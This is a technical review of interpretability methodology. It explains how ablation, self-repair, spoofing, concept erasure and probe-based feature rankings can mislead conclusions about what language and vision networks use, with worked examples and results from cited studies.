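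Oskin recommends ablating directions instead of units, because otherwise researchers will underestimate what a redundant network uses. This is good advice if the direction covers every copy of the information, but Jiang's results show that a direction taken from a probe often misses some copies.

### Later components that compensate

An ablation can also remove something the network was using and still leave the output nearly unchanged, because later components compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and credit Wang and colleagues with discovering it. Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave the key to", which a language model should continue with "Ana". Attention heads called name movers copy the name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, backup heads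 in later layers took over.

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each component directly adds to the score of the correct next token. This is its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the score, and ablating the head reduces that effect to about 0. Without compensation, the score would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it doesn't fall at all, self-repair is 0.5, and the ablation shows no effect even though the head was raising the score in the intact model.

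*The Hydra Effect* examined whether other layers compensate when one is ablated, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experimenters replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated every layer's direct effect. In the examples shown, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased after an earlier layer was ablated, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed.

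Late feed-forward layers also compensated by cancelling less. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If we ablate the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

These effects were so large that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would. Ablation would normally be expected to do at least as much damage, since it can also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units, so its ability to compensate did not come from training with units missing.

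### How much self-repair occurs?

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair was limited to special tasks and whole layers. They ablated individual heads in several language models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after an ablation. For at least one head with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head.

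Some of the compensation came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, and LayerNorm then divides it by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Let S be the scaling factor before the ablation and S' the factor after it. Then

change in score = (S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in direct effect

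If the original score is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5, and S/S' is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the scaling therefore hides more than half the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough guide because the measurements are noisy.

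The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S' was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been contributing to it.

A few neurons also compensated for the ablated head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed between prompts, so an experimenter can't identify a fixed set of backup neurons to ablate along with the head.

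Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of each layer reducing the errors left in the residual stream. If layers work this way, a later head will correct an error that an earlier head did not. As evidence, they copied the input of the name movers into the backup heads, which then began to copy names. But some important heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to be repaired, so this explanation can't hold for the whole network.

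Partial self-repair matters less if researchers only want to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, and they will still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. Components with moderate effects are more likely to be misclassified. When self-repair is complete, the ablation has no effect. This correctly shows that the component was not necessary, but it doesn't show that the component contributed nothing in the intact run.

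### Linear removal leaves nonlinear copies

INLP and LEACE block only linear probes, so a network's later layers may still be able to extract the property nonlinearly. Suppose the property y is 0 or 1, s is randomly +1 or −1, and a layer has the activations h = (y, s × (1 + y)). The first unit equals y, and the second has absolute value 1 when y is 0 and 2 when y is 1.

| y | s | Before removal | After removing the first unit's direction | Size of the second activation |
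|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 2 |

After the removal, the average activation vector is (0, 0) for both values of y. According to the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe fitted in the usual way can then predict y no better than a constant answer. But two units in the next layer can compute the absolute value of the second activation, max(0, h₂) + max(0, −h₂), and subtracting 1 gives y. The removal would pass the refit check and leave the output unchanged even though the network was still using y.

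A nonlinear probe can detect this copy, but no single nonlinear probe detects every possible copy. Jiang cites a 2022 study in which Ravfogel and colleagues blocked one nonlinear classifier from reading a property and found that a different one could still read it. Jiang also compared linear and nonlinear probes on intact activations and found almost no difference at the layers that mattered. However, the linear probes were already over 99% accurate, which left little room for a second, nonlinear copy to improve the score. Comparing the probes after the erasure would be more informative.

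### What a null result needs

Before a null counts as evidence that a network doesn't use a property, the experimenter should report several other results:

- **A refit check at the ablated layer.** The new probe needs enough training examples, and its score should be no higher than scores on shuffled labels. A nonlinear probe should fail too.
- **Refit checks at later layers.** In a transformer, attention can bring the property back from another token position, even if the ablated activations no longer contain it.
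- **A test for compensation.** If the ablated component has a direct effect, the experimenter can repeat the ablation with later components and LayerNorm fixed at their values from the intact run. A drop that appears only then is a sign of self-repair.
- **The largest effect the data allow.** In one of Jayabahu's steering tests, none of 1,000 answers became truthful, which puts a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the true rate. The outcome must also have room to change, since accuracy that starts at chance has little room to fall.

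The phrase-boundary result for BERT meets more of these conditions than most. After the removal, newly trained linear probes failed to recover phrase boundaries, and word accuracy was high enough that it could have dropped a lot. Elazar and colleagues also intervened after the last layer, so no later attention layer could restore the information. The main remaining doubt is whether the output step could use phrase boundaries encoded in a nonlinear form. Even without that doubt, the result would apply only to the last layer, because BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and not at the end.

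## When does an ablation with an effect fail to show that information is used?

A network's performance can drop when an experimenter removes what a probe found, even if the network was not using that information. The replacement value may have caused the drop, the ablation may have removed much more than the probed property, or the network may have needed the removed part for something else. A directional ablation can also change the output through units that contribute nothing in ordinary runs.

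### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson separate two effects of overwriting an activation. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the current input, and "spoofing" is the effect of the replacement value itself. The replacement value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other units' activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Only the effect of deletion is evidence that the network was using the information.

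Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, and the network's output is correct as long as this activation is within 1.5 of its normal value. The table shows how each ablation changes the activation.

| Replacement | Unit normally silent (90% of photographs) | Unit normally active (10%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No change | −20 | 10% |
| Mean (2) | +2 | −18 | 100% |
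| Resample | +20 on a tenth of them | −20 on nine tenths of them | 18% |

No replacement that ignores the input can bring the error rate below 10%, because no value is within 1.5 of both 0 and 20. Those 10% of errors come from deletion, and the additional errors under mean and resample ablation come from spoofing. Mean ablation causes the most errors even though its average squared change (36) is slightly smaller than zero ablation's (40).

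Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed more and more feature maps, using a separate mean for each position in a map. Units in those networks output zero for every negative sum, so the later layers had often received zeros in training, which may be why zero ablation did less damage.

The output of an attention head has no such resting value. In the transformer studied in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, the experimenters had to keep more components to maintain performance when they zeroed the rest than when they replaced them with their means. The paper suggests that this is because all later components read the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb the ones that matter. Using the mean preserves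 whatever the component writes on every input.

Li and Janson propose "optimal ablation", which uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(X), M(X))

Optimal ablation fixes an activation at a*, the constant a that minimizes the expected value of L(M_a(X), M(X)). Here M(X) is the intact network's output on input X, M_a(X) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson usually look for a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Zero and the mean are also constants, so each does at least as much damage as a* on the same data. Resample ablation does too, because its expected damage is an average over many constants. The optimal constant already contains no information about the input, so any extra damage from the other methods must be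 spoofing.

They measured this on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which substitutes the activation from the same sentence with different names and so creates fewer conflicts.

| Method | Damage to a typical component, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
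|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

By this argument, nearly 90% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. So when a component looks important under zero ablation, researchers should check that it also looks important under optimal ablation before concluding that the model uses its information.

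Optimal ablation cannot rule out spoofing altogether because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, every possible value of a component may convey something to the later layers. It can also make a component that the network uses look unused, because the best constant depends on the test data. If an experimenter tests only photographs of dogs, the best constant for a dog unit will be close to its usual value on dogs, and the ablation will do little damage even if the network needs the unit to tell dogs from cats. The test data therefore have to include inputs on which the property differs.

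### Damage from removing most of a layer

Erasing a property can leave little of the layer, as with dependency labels in BERT. In the bracket task in *Refit the Probe*, the network outputs a depth from 0 to 10. INLP removed the maximum of 100 directions in every run, which left 28 dimensions of a 128-unit layer. The table shows the average share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost over four runs.

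| Network | INLP, 32 directions | Random, 32 directions | INLP, 100 directions | Random, 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Removing the directions INLP found caused a loss of 0.86 in the LSTM. That alone would look like strong evidence that the LSTM needed those directions, but removing 100 random directions caused a loss of 0.63. The erasure was also incomplete, since new probes still read the depth with 31% to 45% accuracy, where chance is 9%.

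On the parity task, removing up to 100 random directions reduced performance by at most 0.024. One likely reason is that parity has two possible answers, while depth has eleven. Removing 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, 28/128 ≈ 0.22 of the reading along any fixed direction. If a network encodes odd as +1 and even as −1, the readings shrink to +0.22 and −0.22, and a threshold at zero still separates them. If it encodes depth as a number from 0 to 10, a depth of 10 shrinks to 2.2, which the later layers would read as 2. Real networks lose less than this calculation suggests, perhaps because they rescale activations between layers. Jiang also removed the bracket directions from one of the first three layers, so later layers received the damaged activations, while most of the parity interventions were on the last layer.

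Jiang therefore recommends comparing the bracket results at 32 directions, where the random control lowers the scores of the transformer and both Mamba networks by less than 0.04. This also avoids a ceiling effect. If random removal already lowers the score by 0.64, the real removal can lower it by at most 0.36 more. The LSTM result remains weak at 32 directions because the effect of the random control varied widely between runs.

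For single directions, Jiang also tried a size-matched control. This involved drawing 10,000 random directions and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for a difference of no more than 20%. Removing one of these 200 directions never reduced performance by more than 0.004 on average.

However, the random directions may have been poorly matched to the probe directions in variance. Most of the probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a typical random direction. Even if all the variation in a 128-unit layer lay along a single line, only about 200 of 10,000 random directions would carry more than about five times the average. When too few directions qualified, Jiang's procedure accepted less similar ones. Directions built from the layer's main axes of variation would be easier to match to the probe directions.

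Even a perfectly matched control shows only that the ablated directions matter more than others. It doesn't show whether the network needed the target property or a correlated one, which was the problem with Kumar's classifiers.

### Parts that are needed but do not carry the content

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the three games.

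Each of these transistors is only a switch that takes part in simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that are not specific to any game. The lesion shows that Donkey Kong depended on such an operation in a way that the other games did not, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

A network can produce the same pattern. Suppose the toy network has another middle unit, h₄, whose activation is 20 on every photograph, and the dog score is 2h₁ − h₂ + h₄ − 20.

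| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Score with h₄ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 5 | 15 | −5 |
| Cat | 1 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The activation of h₄ is 20 on every input, so it carries no information about whether the input is a dog. Zeroing it still makes the network miss every dog that scored below 20, while its answers for other animals stay correct, which makes the unit look like a dog detector. Mean ablation avoids this mistake because the mean is also 20, so the network's output doesn't change.

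Mean ablation doesn't help if the unit's activation varies. In Haufe's example, the first unit holds posture plus brightness and the second holds brightness alone. Suppose a network subtracts the second from the first and outputs "sitting" if the result is above 0.5. It classifies all four photographs correctly. It gets three right if the second unit is set to zero, and two right if that unit is set to its mean of 2. The network uses the second unit for information about brightness, but an experimenter who measured only the effect on posture classification could easily conclude that the unit encodes posture.

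Three controls can help:

- **A probe on the ablated part alone.** In this example, a probe restricted to the second unit would perform at chance on posture. But chance accuracy does not prove that a unit has no part in encoding a property, since the property may be the XOR of two units.
- **Tests of other behaviours.** If the ablation also harms judgements that have nothing to do with posture, the unit probably has a more general role. This covers only the behaviours the experimenter thinks to test. Jonas and Kording used three games, and a fourth might have needed the same transistors as Donkey Kong.
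- **A replacement from a matched input.** This is noising, here with a photograph that differs only in posture. Both bright photographs give the second unit an activation of 4, so the copy changes nothing, and the unit cannot be what tells the network the posture. The conclusion is only as good as the match, because any other difference between the photographs could also affect the result.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

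Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for an intervention on a direction to succeed even though the network does not normally pass the information through the units involved. Their example is a network that receives a number x and outputs the same number:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit is called disconnected because it varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

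Now take the direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. Copying the position along v̂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 works as follows:

1. The positions along v̂ are 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second.
2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v̂, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

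The network now responds as if x were 5, although the third unit still has its old value. The patch took a difference that existed only in the first unit and added part of it to the second.

Makelov and colleagues use patching here, but directional ablation has the same problem. This is what happens when x = 5:

| What is removed | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2.5, −2.5, 5) | 0 |
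| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2.5, 2.5, 5) | 10 |
| The first and second units | (0, 0, 5) | 5 |

Removing both of the units that make up v̂ doesn't change the output, but removing v̂ reduces the output to zero for every x, which makes v̂ look essential. A probe along v̂ would also recover x perfectly, since the position along v̂ is always x/√2.

Checking the size of the altered activations would not reveal the problem, because the patched vector (3, 2, 1) has a length of about 3.7, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary run with x = 5. The vector is abnormal because the second unit is active at all. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a recent study by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push a network's states outside their normal distribution and activate hidden pathways.

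An ordinary probe would probably not find v̂. With the usual penalty on large weights, it would give equal weight to the first and third units and no weight to the second, which never varies. Removing the probe's direction sets all three activations to zero, so the output falls to zero because x is gone. The danger of finding a misleading direction like v̂ is greater when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way.

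Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on GPT-2 Small by looking for a direction that encodes which name comes first in sentences of the Ana and Ben type. They searched once in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task, and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% removes the preference and higher values reverse it.

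| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The readable part is what remains after subtracting the part that the next step multiplies by zero. For the feed-forward layer, Makelov and colleagues calculated the readable part from the layer's output weights. For the residual stream, they approximated it from the weights of three name movers. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

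In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, the subtraction used in directional ablation, h − (v·h)v, closely imitated an edit that makes the model state a false fact. This required a suitable v, which was allowed to have any length. On the measure of success used, 1 means that the model is certain of the false answer. With only the readable part of v, every score fell below 0.001.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this more generally. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. The same happens under ablation in the three-unit network, where removing one direction lowers the output by 5 and removing the perpendicular one raises it by 5.

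Directions trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) often have a larger effect than replacing the whole state. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing one trained direction in the last state before the output shifted the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing that whole state did. The standard training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place.

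For an ablation, the equivalent control is to remove the entire component that contains the direction. This control is informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the residual stream, because removing the whole residual stream would stop the model from working, regardless of the direction's role.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the effect in the feed-forward layer an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers behind DAS dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They consider such effects ordinary in representations that are spread over many units. In their view, the three-unit network can be described as computing x − x + x, where two contributions cancel and one remains. Makelov and colleagues accept that if we rotate the axes of this network,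 v̂ takes over the role of the third unit.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test based on the readable part rejects good directions. They apply it to the third unit, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). This direction has an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching the readable part keeps only 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on using the short vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which here is (0, 2, 1)/√5. With that vector, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but this calculation shows that it weakens it.

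Their broader criticism still holds for this network. The network has a single output, so it has only one readable direction. The readable parts of v̂ and the third unit both lie along that direction, so both pass the test. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the readable part can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional subspace of the layer's 3,072 dimensions, so the test is better at telling directions apart.

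Another objection is that DAS may have found nothing in that layer. Patching its direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the original task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so a patch that removes almost half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

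They also consider whether the layer might contain two real signals that cancel. They think this is unlikely to be common, because by their argument a suitable direction should exist in almost every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. But researchers have found attention heads that counteract one another, so cancellation is hard to exclude in any single case. Removing the whole layer cannot distinguish a dormant pathway from a cancelling pair, since neither has a net effect.

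In the three-unit network, these two descriptions describe the same computation and predict the same result for every experiment. In both, the first two units together contribute nothing to the output for any ordinary input, so the large effect of ablating v̂ does not show that the network relies on those units to pass on x.

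## Are the features and layers a probe reads best the ones the model uses?

Researchers use probes both to test whether a layer holds a property and to decide where in a network to look. They often treat the features with the largest probe weights, or the layer with the most accurate probe, as where the network handles the property. In Hayne and colleagues' image networks, this approach would often have selected units whose removal did little damage. Later studies found similar mismatches in language models and vision transformers, though some of these result from how the researchers ranked the features or intervened on them.

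### Ranking units in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT by their relevance to a grammatical property such as tense or gender:

- Rank the units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Fit a probe that assumes each unit's activations follow a bell curve, and repeatedly add the unit that most improves its accuracy (greedy selection).
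- Use no probe. Average each unit's activation for each value of the property, and rank the units by how far the averages differ (difference of means).

The difference of means might be a better guide than probe weights. For Haufe's four photographs, the difference is (1, 0), which picks out only the unit that responds to posture, while the probe's weights rank both units equally.

When Antverg and Belinkov trained probes on only the top-ranked units, ranking them by greedy selection worked best for small sets, and ranking them by probe weights worked best for large ones. Ranking by difference of means usually did worse than both. But accuracy also depended on the type of probe. In some cases, one type did better with the units in reverse order than the other type did with its own top-ranked units.

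To find out which units BERT used, researchers changed the top-ranked ones and let the later layers run as usual. If the change affects only tense, BERT should predict "made" instead of "makes". If it predicts "prepared", other information has changed too. The researchers therefore counted how often BERT predicted the right word with the wrong value of the property, such as the wrong tense.

Setting units to zero hardly worked. They could zero about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before BERT made more mistakes, and the mistakes were mostly common words such as "and" or, later, stray punctuation. It was more effective to shift each unit towards its average for another value of the property:

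h'ᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ × (new averageᵢ − old averageᵢ)

The factor αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. For gender in Spanish, shifting the 50 layer-2 units with the largest difference of means gave the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, and 49% of predictions were wrong in some way. Zeroing the same units gave 0% and 1%, respectively.

The table shows the share of predictions with the right word and the wrong value, at the point where shifting more units stopped helping. The number of shifted units is in brackets.

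| Property | Layer | Probe weights | Greedy selection | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
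| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Greedy selection was the best ranking for probing with a few units, but it was the worst or joint worst in eight of the nine rows. Ranking by the difference of means was the best in five rows and never needed more units than the other rankings. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference of means tends to select units that the model uses.

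The test favours that ranking, however, because the intervention shifts each unit in proportion to the difference the ranking is based on. Suppose the averages differ by 2 for unit A and by 0.5 for unit B. With α = 8, the intervention shifts A by 16 but B by only 4, so a ranking that puts A first may change more predictions even if the later layers give B more weight. Consistent with this, the difference of means also caused more mistakes unrelated to the property. A fairer test would scale the shifts so that each ranking changed the activations by the same total amount.

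This study appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference. The more recent studies below are preprints, and their largest model has about 9 billion parameters.

### A truth probe split into SAE features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a similar question about SAE features. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether a statement was true. At layer 20, a probe direction still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways:

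alignment of feature i = |w·dᵢ|
sensitivity of feature i = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

Here w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the feature's activation, and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Sensitivity measures how fast M changes when fᵢ changes slightly.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though this is still far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues removed these shared features from the activations, then did the same with equally large sets of random features and of "probe-only" features, which were highly aligned but not among the most sensitive. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

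Removing the shared features was likely to change more answers than removing the probe-only features, because the experimenters had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the output. To a first approximation, removing feature i changes M by −fᵢ × ∂M/∂fᵢ. The shared features all have a large |∂M/∂fᵢ|, and the definition of "probe-only" excludes the features for which it is largest. The gap was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

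Sensitivity alone did not guarantee an effect, as this comparison of sets of 16 features shows:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Alignment and sensitivity (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

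Removing a sensitive feature has no effect if its activation is already zero. The effects of several features can also cancel out, because the ranking doesn't depend on whether each one pushes towards "True" or "False".

The first row matters most for whether a probe can find the features a model uses. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features without using the model's output. They fitted a mask to find the features that contribute most to the probe's reading, where a feature's contribution is its activation times its alignment, fᵢ × (w·dᵢ). A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3, so ranking by alignment would put them in the wrong order. Only 3 of the 16 features chosen by contribution were among the 16 most aligned, and removing the 16 chosen by contribution changed nearly three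 times as many answers as removing the 16 most aligned. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activation, which is a narrower conclusion than their title suggests.

The weights of a probe can also be arbitrary, in which case there is no single answer to which features it relies on most. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes with several penalties on large weights. All of them were at least 98% accurate in training, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed with the penalty. Of the top 30 in the probe with no penalty, 23 stayed in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest.

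The random control is weak because most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones changes almost nothing. The 16 most aligned features are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but changed fewer answers. The size of the change to the activation vector therefore can't explain why removing the shared features changed more answers.

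*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports an extreme case of alignment without activation, in which an SAE direction matches a feature's direction but is inactive when that feature is present. Bal used a small artificial network whose true features were known. A well-trained SAE had directions that closely matched 22 of them, but ablating the match had no effect for 2 of the 22. In a badly trained SAE, ablation had no effect for 17 of 22. Suppose a network represents beagles and bookcases in opposite directions along one axis. If we ignore the sign, a single SAE direction matches both. But an SAE feature cannot have a negative activation, so if this one is active on beagles, it is inactive on bookcases, and ablating it there changes nothing. In GPT-2 Small, Bal found one such case among seven matched features, which are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

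### Separate circuits for the probe and the next token

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier features produce a probe's reading. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that rewrites the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum of a few active features. Researchers normally use transcoders to trace which features raised the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues traced both that score and the probe's reading, then removed the features that mattered for the score, the reading or both.

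The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. The intact probe readings were 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness.

| Features removed | Toxicity reading | Next token changed | Truthfulness reading | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

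Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation and conclude that representing a concept and producing a token depend on separable circuits. But much of the contrast follows from how they formed the groups. They put a feature in the "only in the probe's circuit" group because it contributed to the probe and did not appear in the token's circuit, so removing it would be expected to lower the probe's reading without affecting the token.

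The features in both circuits are more informative, because the selection did not separate them in advance. For truthfulness, removing these shared features eliminated 93% of the probe's reading and changed the next token in 67% of cases, so most of what the probe read depended on features that also helped produce the output. The shared features mattered less for toxicity, where removing them changed the next token in only 38% of cases.

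The next token is also a narrow measure of use. Information that a passage is toxic might affect whether the model refuses a request several sentences later. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern for toxicity was similar, but for truthfulness, removing the features found only in the probe's circuit changed neither the probe's reading nor the next token.

### A probe direction that restored no answers

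*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared a probe's direction with a different kind of direction in Minerva-7B, a language model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. The researchers gave the model prompts containing a false claim, such as a question about London's population that called London the capital of France. In 25 cases the model went along with the falsehood even though the researchers could read the correct name from its later layers. They then removed one direction at a time from layers 19 to 29 and counted the corrected answers.

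| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| The probe for false claims | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| The true name | 0 of 25 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that a property can be linearly decodable without controlling the model's output. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, partly because they removed the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61% accurate and guessing would give 50%. They did not test the direction at layer 10, where accuracy reached 77%.

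The test also measured the wrong effect. The probe separates prompts with false claims from prompts with true ones. If the model uses that signal, it presumably does so to detect and reject false claims. Removing the signal should then cause more mistakes, and there is no reason to expect it to correct existing ones. A better experiment would remove the signal on prompts where Minerva had rejected the false claim and count how often the model then accepted the claim.

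An effect was easier to get with the successful direction because it raises the score of the false name, so removing it makes that name harder to produce. Davide and Collovà confirmed this by removing the direction of the true name on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, which made the name disappear from 99 answers. This shows that the directions control individual words, but not how the model comes to treat one claim as true.

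### Readable layers in a network that counts

A probe can read a layer well because the layer still carries information that an earlier layer computed. Palit and colleagues point out that the residual stream accumulates what every layer writes, so they study the layer where the probe's reading rises most steeply instead of the one where the probe is most accurate.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines this question in a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each one as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the network computes its answer from CLS. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from each kind of token, and used activation patching to see which tokens affected the answer.

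| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Yes, when it adds or hides an object |
| Object | Middle | Fairly low, but rising | Yes |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | No |
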